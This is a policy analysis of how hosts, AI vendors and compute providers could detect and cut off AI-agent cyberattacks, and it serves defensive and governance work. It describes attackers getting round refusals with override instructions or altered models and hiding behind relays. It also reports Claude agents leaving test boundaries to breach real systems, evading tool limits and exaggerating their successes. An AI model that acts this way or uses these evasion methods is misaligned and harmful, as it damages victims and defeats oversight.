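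| Time to replace a server (g) | Time to finish if each server lasts 2 hours | Time to finish if each lasts 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 6 hours 10 minutes | 6 hours 55 minutes |
| 1 hour | 8 hours | 17 hours |
| 24 hours | 54 hours | over 11 days |

With a five-minute gap, hosts can remove every server within half an hour and still delay the agent by less than an hour. Most of the two-thirds of the harm classed as averted under the formula would still happen, a little later. A longer delay is useful if the targets can change their passwords or repair the flaw before the agent returns.

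Agents can already do much of the work that used to make re-hosting slow, as GTG-20006's agents did when they registered domains and configured servers. But an agent can't make a host approve its order, so hosts control the slowest part of re-hosting for attackers who rent. A host could let new customers receive visitors immediately but limit how many unrelated addresses their servers can connect to during the first day. Most small businesses would never notice, but a scanning agent would have to wait, buy older accounts or use a host without that limit.

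For attackers who hijack cloud accounts, g depends on whether the host blocks individual addresses or locks the attacker out of the whole account. The agents in Google's case could switch immediately to another of the victim's addresses, so blocking addresses one at a time would have been nearly useless. Locking the attacker out would have removed all the addresses together, and the attacker would have had to break into another organisation to continue in the same way. That might take minutes with cloud credentials that were already stolen, or days without them.

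Removing the attacker's server leaves web shells on the victims' machines. *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that put them in more than 40 locations over 26 minutes. If the attacker has kept a list of the web shells, a new server can reconnect to them. The victim or the victim's host has to remove them, and missing one may be enough to let the agent back in.

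### Which traces a host can see

Dekel and Fakterman (2026) report in *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* that attacking agents used standard tools but left distinctive traces. Their team at Unit 42 tracked more than ten campaigns between July and September 2026. In each, the attacker planted a web shell through a vulnerable web application and then let an agent take over, while a person set the goals and made the important decisions.

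The clearest sign that an agent was in control was the speed of its commands. Faisal reports a median gap between commands of 1.4 seconds for the agent and 23.9 seconds for a human. The agents also organised their commands under section headings and wrote unusually detailed comments. In more than half of the campaigns, the scripts contained notes explaining what the agents were doing and why.

Other agents have left different evidence. Unit 42 learned how one attacking agent worked because the agent had started a file server in its home directory, exposing its files to the internet. According to IT Brew, the attacker in that campaign tried to exploit more than 460 targets, and Unit 42 could confirm only three successes. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Helped Breach an Enterprise Network in Under 10 Hours* describes several agents working in parallel during the ten-hour intrusion, with structured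 files passing information between their sessions.

Most of this evidence is more useful to the victim than to the attacker's host. The table shows what a host could observe without opening a customer's files or reading the content of their traffic. These are judgements about ordinary hosting, since Unit 42 didn't test whether a host could see its traces.

| Trace | Could a host see it without reading customer data? |
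|---|---|
| Headings, comments and reasoning notes in scripts | No |
| Structured files passed between agents | No, unless the attacker exposes them to the internet |
| Very short gaps between commands | Perhaps, if each command opens a new connection |
| Connections to thousands of unrelated addresses | Yes, in records of where traffic goes |
| An exposed file server or control panel | Yes, by checking its own addresses from outside |
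| Requests to list a customer's cloud services in many regions | Yes, if the host is the cloud provider that receives them |
| Several servers ordered with the same payment details | Yes, in its sales records |

Cloud providers have an advantage over other hosts because an agent exploring a hijacked cloud account has to send its requests to the provider. In one of Unit 42's cases, an agent inside an American hospitality and gaming company's AWS account listed 20 kinds of service across eight regions, then immediately targeted payment and financial data. AWS could compare such a burst of requests with the customer's usual behaviour. An administrator taking inventory of the company's systems might look similar, so a quick call to the customer would be safer than an automatic suspension.

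Hosting companies can check even more easily for exposed control panels and file servers, and doing so doesn't intrude on customers' private data because these are visible to the whole internet. Microsoft connected the intrusion at the internet provider to CyberStrikeAI through a web page of this kind. But the tool was built for authorised tests, so finding its panel would justify asking the customer what they are testing, not disconnecting them immediately. A careful attacker can also hide the panel behind a login or restrict who can connect.

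Finding agent software on a server is almost no evidence of misuse. The agent that exposed its own files was Hermes, according to IT Brew. Mittwald advertises ready-made templates for running Hermes Agent on its hosting, and presumably almost all the customers who use them are legitimate. If a host like this suspended everyone with agent software, it would suspend the customers it advertises to.

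These signs would therefore work best for deciding which complaints to open first. A report of port scanning normally ranks last, but a desk could move it up if traffic records show that the server contacted 50,000 addresses in the past hour, or if the server has an attack tool's control panel open to the internet. Software could run both checks within seconds of receiving the report.

Attackers can remove some traces of an agent by telling it not to write headings or explanations. Hiding its speed would hinder the attack more. At the median gaps between commands that Unit 42 measured, an agent would take about 19 minutes to run 800 commands, and a human would take more than five hours. An agent that slowed down to pass for a human would therefore give the abuse desk hours more to respond.

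## Who runs the model: vendor accounts, stolen access and self-hosted models

An agent that loses one server can continue from another, but it still needs a model to choose its next step. An attacker can open an account with a vendor such as Anthropic or Google, use access that somebody else pays for, or run a self-hosted model. That choice determines who can see the attacker's instructions and who can stop the attacker from using the model.

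| Where the attacker gets the model | What the vendor sees | What the model server's host sees | Who can cut off the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker's own vendor account | Instructions, replies and the results of commands | Little, since the vendor controls the machine | The vendor |
| A victim's vendor account or key | The same, but under the victim's name | Little, since the vendor controls the machine | The vendor or the victim |
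| A victim's exposed model server | Nothing | A busy machine that strangers can reach | The victim or the host |
| A self-hosted model on a rented or hijacked cloud machine | Nothing | A busy machine and the account that pays for it | The host, or the victim if the account is hijacked |
| A self-hosted model on the attacker's own machine | Nothing | There is no host | Nobody, unless the police seize the machine |

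The table leaves out the host of the attack-facing server, which sees the same scans and logins in every case.

### Accounts that a vendor can ban

A vendor sees much more of an attack than an abuse desk does, because it receives the operator's instructions and usually the output of each command.

Vendors can also catch attackers earlier than hosts can. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) analyses 832 accounts the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 560 (67%) had used AI to prepare attacks, for example by writing malware, and a host gets no complaints about a program that hasn't run yet. Another 54 accounts (6.5%) had used AI to move between machines inside a network they had already breached. That traffic may never leave the victim's network, so an outside host wouldn't see it.

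Anthropic scored 33% of the accounts as at least medium risk in the first six months and 56% in the next six. Anthropic takes the increase as a sign that AI is making attackers more dangerous. That may be right, but the share would also have risen if the company had become better at catching serious attackers.

The number of techniques an attacker used was a poor guide to their skill, since the least skilled used about 16 on average and the most skilled about 20. A more reliable sign of a dangerous attacker was software that let the model carry out successive stages of an attack with little human input. A vendor has to look at many requests together to notice such software.

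Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that in September 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002, used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins. The group disguised its work as ordinary security tests. Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, at times carrying out several operations per second, and this sustained activity eventually led to detection.

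Anthropic then spent ten days working out the extent of the operation. It banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

Ten days is quick for an espionage investigation, but an agent can do a lot of damage in that time. In Anthropic's examples, Claude took one to four hours to find and exploit a flaw, and two to six hours to extract a victim's database. Even at the slower speeds, one agent could have done both more than 20 times in ten days if Anthropic had left every account open until the end. Banning accounts one at a time reduces that harm but alerts the group that it is being watched, much as a host's notice alerts a customer who is the attacker.

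The bans also left parts of the operation intact. The group ran its attack tools on separate penetration-testing machines, which a ban on Claude accounts doesn't switch off. If the group rented those machines, the hosting providers could have disconnected them. The group also seems to have given other teams its access to some victims' systems, and the victims had to close that access themselves. Anthropic says it informed "industry partners", but it is unclear whether they included any hosting providers.

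### Attackers that bans don't count

The 832 accounts include only the banned ones for which Anthropic had enough detail to study the attackers' techniques, and they don't show how many attackers it missed. Even if Anthropic had banned no other accounts, the total number of attackers could be about 1,000 if it caught 80% of them, or about 83,000 if it caught 1%.

A vendor also can't see what attackers do with another company's model. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a criminal group that planned to attack many organisations through a previously unknown flaw in a system administration tool. Google was highly confident that the group had used AI to find and exploit the flaw, partly because the exploit code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. But Google didn't think the group had used Gemini, so it had no account to ban and instead worked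 with the tool's maker to disrupt the plan.

It is also hard to know where banned users go. Some come back, and Google found attackers using automated registration to replace the accounts they lost. Others may switch vendors, run their own model or give up. If vendors shared payment details and login addresses from banned accounts, they could recognise some returning customers, and so could hosts.

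Relays make this harder because they pass requests on to AI services and hide who sent them. Cimpanu (2026), in *Network of 10,000 AI servers masks Chinese malicious activity*, reports that the security company Team Cymru found more than 10,000 such servers. In a sample of 100, the traffic went mostly from China to large Western services. Many of the people using them may not have been hacking anyone. Some groups of servers appeared to help people get around regional bans, and others seemed to be collecting leading models' answers to copy their capabilities.

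The vendor sees the relay's address instead of the user's. If the relay runs on a rented server, the host can disconnect it. The host would probably need the vendor's help to identify an abusive relay, because ordinary companies use the same kind of software to reduce their AI bills. A vendor that has seen one relay carry requests from dozens of hacked accounts could send the host a much stronger complaint than one based on a firewall log. But removing one relay would achieve little if its operator can replace it as easily as a phisher replaces a page.

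### What Anthropic found in its own logs

Anthropic's experience with its own models offers some evidence on whether complaints or logs are better for finding out what an agent has done. Anthropic owned or was testing these agents, and nobody there meant them to attack outsiders.

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude had left the intended boundaries of a security test and compromised the real systems of three organisations. According to McKerchar's *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed that one of its own test agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face, not in response to a complaint about Claude. The earliest compromise dated from April.

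SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that the search missed a batch of transcripts, and that Anthropic later disclosed another break-in from January 2026. The disclosure came in September, about eight months after the break-in, although the company had its own records of what the model had done.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, covers less serious behaviour. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and reached data that was supposed to require a token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic says the known cases had minimal impact and that it notified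 every agency involved.

One of these cases shows why such acts can go without a complaint. In July, according to Fortune's October coverage, Claude sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a website run by the Philadelphia police, and the site marked it as spam. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that the police learned where the tip had come from when Anthropic told them on 7 October. They had little reason to trace it, because a public tip line presumably gets many useless messages from people.

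In these cases the logs revealed acts that the victims had apparently not traced to Claude. But we know only about the cases the logs revealed, so we can't tell from them how often a complaint would have worked. The logs were also useful only once somebody searched them, which took months. Finding attackers among a vendor's customers is harder, because the vendor has far more conversations to search and some business customers have switched logging off.

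### Access that somebody else pays for

An attacker can steal someone else's access instead of opening an account. This is called LLMjacking, after large language models (LLMs), the type of AI behind most chatbots and agents.

Microsoft sued a group of this kind in December 2024, after noticing in July that strangers were using its customers' API keys, the passwords that programs use to reach its AI services. In February 2025 it named four alleged members of the group, which it calls Storm-2139, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. According to Microsoft, they had collected keys that customers had exposed in public, altered what the services would do, and resold the access. Buyers used it to make, among other things, sexual images of celebrities without their consent.

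A court let Microsoft seize a website that was central to Storm-2139's business. Some suspected members then wrote to Microsoft's lawyers to blame others. The group sold image generation rather than hacking agents, but someone who wanted to run an agent could buy stolen access the same way.

When an attacker uses a stolen key, the vendor still sees the requests but links them to the customer whose key was stolen. Banning that customer would punish the victim. Cancelling the key stops the thief and lets the customer continue with a new one. Lawsuits take much longer, but they can target the people who keep supplying the keys.

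In October 2026, the security company Symantec described an agent that looks for models to take over. Poireault (2026), in *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*, explains that Symantec had set up a decoy server that looked like an unprotected AI service. The attackers took it for a real model and sent it the agent's full instructions. The instructions described about 74 tools and told the model to work for up to 100,000 steps without asking a human, finding targets, breaking into them, stealing databases and passwords, and installing cryptocurrency miners.

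The decoy didn't carry out the instructions, so the case shows what the attackers wanted but not how many victims they had or how well the agent worked. The decoy also logged more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Markovic (2026), in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*, says these were mainly searches for open models, tests of stolen keys and attempts to find exposed configuration files, rather than attempts to run an agent.

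If the exposed server runs its own model, no vendor sees the instructions or has an account to ban. The hosting provider can see that the server accepts requests from strangers, and can warn its owner. Client notification suits this case especially well because the owner is a victim and, unlike most customers who receive abuse notices, loses processing time or pays vendor fees as a result of the misuse.

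Markovic notes that most AI tools use the same interface, so attackers can find many kinds of exposed models with a single scanner. A host could scan its own addresses the same way before anyone complains, checking only whether a server answers without a password. It could then send the owner the address, the port and an explanation of the risk, since detailed notices were more effective in Vasek and Moore's experiment.

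At the median gap of 1.4 seconds between commands that Unit 42 measured in its agents, an agent would take about 39 hours to complete 100,000 steps, if each step were one command. An owner who acted on a notice within 24 hours could stop it before it finished, although it might have stolen a great deal by then. A warning before anyone had found the server would be better still, but exploitable services rank last on M3AAWG's list, so an overworked desk may never send one.

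Some exposed servers are gateways that connect a company's staff to a paid vendor account. When an attacker uses one, the vendor sees the instructions coming from the company's address, but the gateway's logs may show where they originated. Neither the vendor nor the company can trace the attacker alone, so the vendor should warn the company and ask for the logs before the company wipes the machine.

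### Models that attackers run themselves

An attacker can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the trained parameters, and run it without a vendor. The attacker must then supply the hardware and work within the model's capabilities.

*BOSSAI* (November 2026) describes the security company Acronis' investigation of a lone operator in Taiwan who had built a network of 12 AI agents and used it against hundreds of organisations in eleven countries. Commercial models helped to build the infrastructure but repeatedly refused to look for flaws or exploit them. Several required proof that the work was legal and stopped when the operator gave none. Chinese open-source models also refused, and their replies included lectures about the law.

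The operator fell back on local models altered not to refuse requests. These were less effective and short of computing power. The agents made mistakes and produced more material than one person could handle. They also skipped some promising targets, including a Honduran military base, because they had classified them as out of scope.

The refusals therefore made the attacks less effective but didn't prevent them. The operator still breached universities and emergency services providers and stole medical data. This is one case, and operators who gave up after a refusal would be much less likely to be investigated. Still, it suggests that cutting someone off from the best models can reduce the harm they do even if they don't stop.

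Acronis describes the altered models as running locally, which could mean on the operator's home computer or on a rented server. The hosting provider could have switched them off if they ran on a rented server; otherwise, someone would have had to find the operator first.

Other attackers get computing power from their victims. Google suspects that UNC6508, a Chinese-linked espionage group, ran an open-weight model inside cloud accounts it had broken into. Ticong (2026) explains in *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* that this let the group avoid vendors' monitoring and left detection largely to the victims' own cloud security. The group's usual targets included research institutions, which already use so much computing power that they can easily overlook one more model.

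UNC6508 stayed in some research networks for more than a year, so even a slow abuse desk would have had time to help. But no outsider would have complained about a model that only answered the group's questions. The cloud provider would have had to notice the extra machines itself, or the customer would have had to question the bill.

In another case, the host had a better opportunity to act. In April 2026 (the date SiliconANGLE reports), an attacker used an access token left exposed on GitHub to enter a victim's cloud account, then rented machines with graphics processors, the chips that run most large models, at the victim's expense. According to SecurityBrief US, the attacker also asked for a higher quota, the provider's limit on how much of this hardware a customer can use.

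A quota request is a convenient warning sign because it comes before the extra machines start, the host has to approve it, and the host can check it without reading any customer data. Before granting a sudden increase, the host could call the customer on a number already on file. This would delay some genuine customers by a few hours, but it could save customers whose accounts had been stolen from a large bill.

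If the customer confirms a break-in, Ticong advises ending the attacker's sessions and replacing stolen credentials before removing the attacker's machines, since otherwise the attacker can start new ones. Changing a password alone leaves existing machines running. A host's notice could include both points, because many customers will never have dealt with a break-in before.

In Operation Snowball, which lasted more than two weeks, an agent attacked a European telecoms company and 13 organisations that used its data centre and cloud services. *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the agent used DeepSeek Flash, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with instructions meant to override its refusals. The surviving transcripts contained no refusals, in contrast to the BOSSAI case. An attacker who meets a refusal may therefore only need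 a different model or different instructions.

It is unclear where the DeepSeek model ran. DeepSeek sells access to its models and has released many for download. If the operator used DeepSeek's own service, DeepSeek could have seen the instructions and closed the account. If another company ran the model for its customers, that company could have done the same. If the operator rented a machine and installed the model there, only the machine's host could have acted. A victim who knows only the model's name therefore can't tell whom to contact.

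The agent's files were easier to find. The security company Malbear Labs found the attacker's working directory during a routine search for directories open to the internet. It held more than 70 transcripts and the agent's reports on its progress. If the operator had rented that server, its host could have found the directory with the same kind of search and had days to stop the agent.

Those reports mention millions of patient records, but it is not known whether Malbear checked this with the victims. Caution is sensible because Claude often exaggerated its successes when GTG-1002 used it.

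### Asking compute providers to watch

When the model runs on rented hardware, the host is the only company that can switch it off, and ordinary complaints won't lead to the model. Researchers have therefore proposed a more active role for compute providers, the hosts that rent out hardware for AI.

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that providers verify the identity of customers who want to use more than a set amount of computing power, with checks modelled on those of banks. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Heim, Fist and colleagues, suggested that providers also keep records, verify what customers are doing and enforce the rules. Both proposals focus mainly on companies that develop very powerful models, as did the AI part of the US customer-identification plan.

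Training a leading model takes thousands of processors for weeks or months, but an attacker's agent can run on one machine with a few processors, which is enough for many open-weight models. A hardware threshold low enough to include attackers would also include students, small companies and hobbyists, and raising it to exclude those users would miss nearly all attackers.

Identity checks would also do little against UNC6508, because the hijacked accounts belonged to real institutions that would pass them. The checks would be more useful against someone like the BOSSAI operator, if that person had rented the hardware.

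Providers could also monitor how customers use the hardware. Heim and colleagues argue that a provider can often tell whether a machine is training or running a model, and how much computing it has used, from information the provider largely already has. This protects the customer's privacy but can't reveal an attack, because a model planning break-ins may load the processors in much the same way as one answering questions about insurance.

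To tell them apart reliably, the provider would have to read the instructions, and with them the medical notes, legal advice and unpublished code of a huge number of innocent customers. The EU bans laws that impose general monitoring on hosts, so a European government would have trouble requiring this.

Encryption is another obstacle, because a customer's requests normally reach the rented machine encrypted and the provider can't read them without looking inside it. Some newer processors also offer confidential computing, which encrypts data in a way meant to stop even the provider from reading it. Hospitals and banks have good reasons to want this, and banning it would make their data less safe in order to expose a small number of attackers.

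False alarms would be a problem even for software that needed no private data. Suppose a provider has 100,000 customers running models, 50 of them attackers, and its software flags 90% of the attackers and 1% of everyone else. It would flag 45 attackers and about 1,000 innocent customers, so only about 4% of its warnings would be correct. That is below the 10% threshold in the earlier suspension example, so under that example's assumptions, automatic suspension would do more harm than good.

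A phone call would be a more reasonable response. Internet providers reported that a support call costs €8 to €16, so calling everyone flagged would cost roughly €8,000 to €17,000. Asking a company about its AI system would take longer than a support call, and an attacker could lie. But the total is modest for a provider with 100,000 customers, so the cost objection seems weaker than the privacy objection. The industry's complaint that customers might move to providers with fewer checks is harder to dismiss.

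Some companies run open-weight models for their customers and charge by the request. They already process customers' instructions, so they could screen them for attacks, much as Anthropic does, without breaking into a customer's machine. Customers who object could rent bare hardware instead. Attackers could too, but they would have to do more work and would leave payment records with a host.

When an abuse report leads a host to a server that has clearly been attacking somebody, the abuse desk could also check whether the same customer rents machines with graphics processors, disconnect those too, and preserve their contents where the law allows. This could stop the model as well as the attack, and it requires no monitoring of other customers. It fails if the attacker rents the two machines from different hosts, unless those hosts compare their records.
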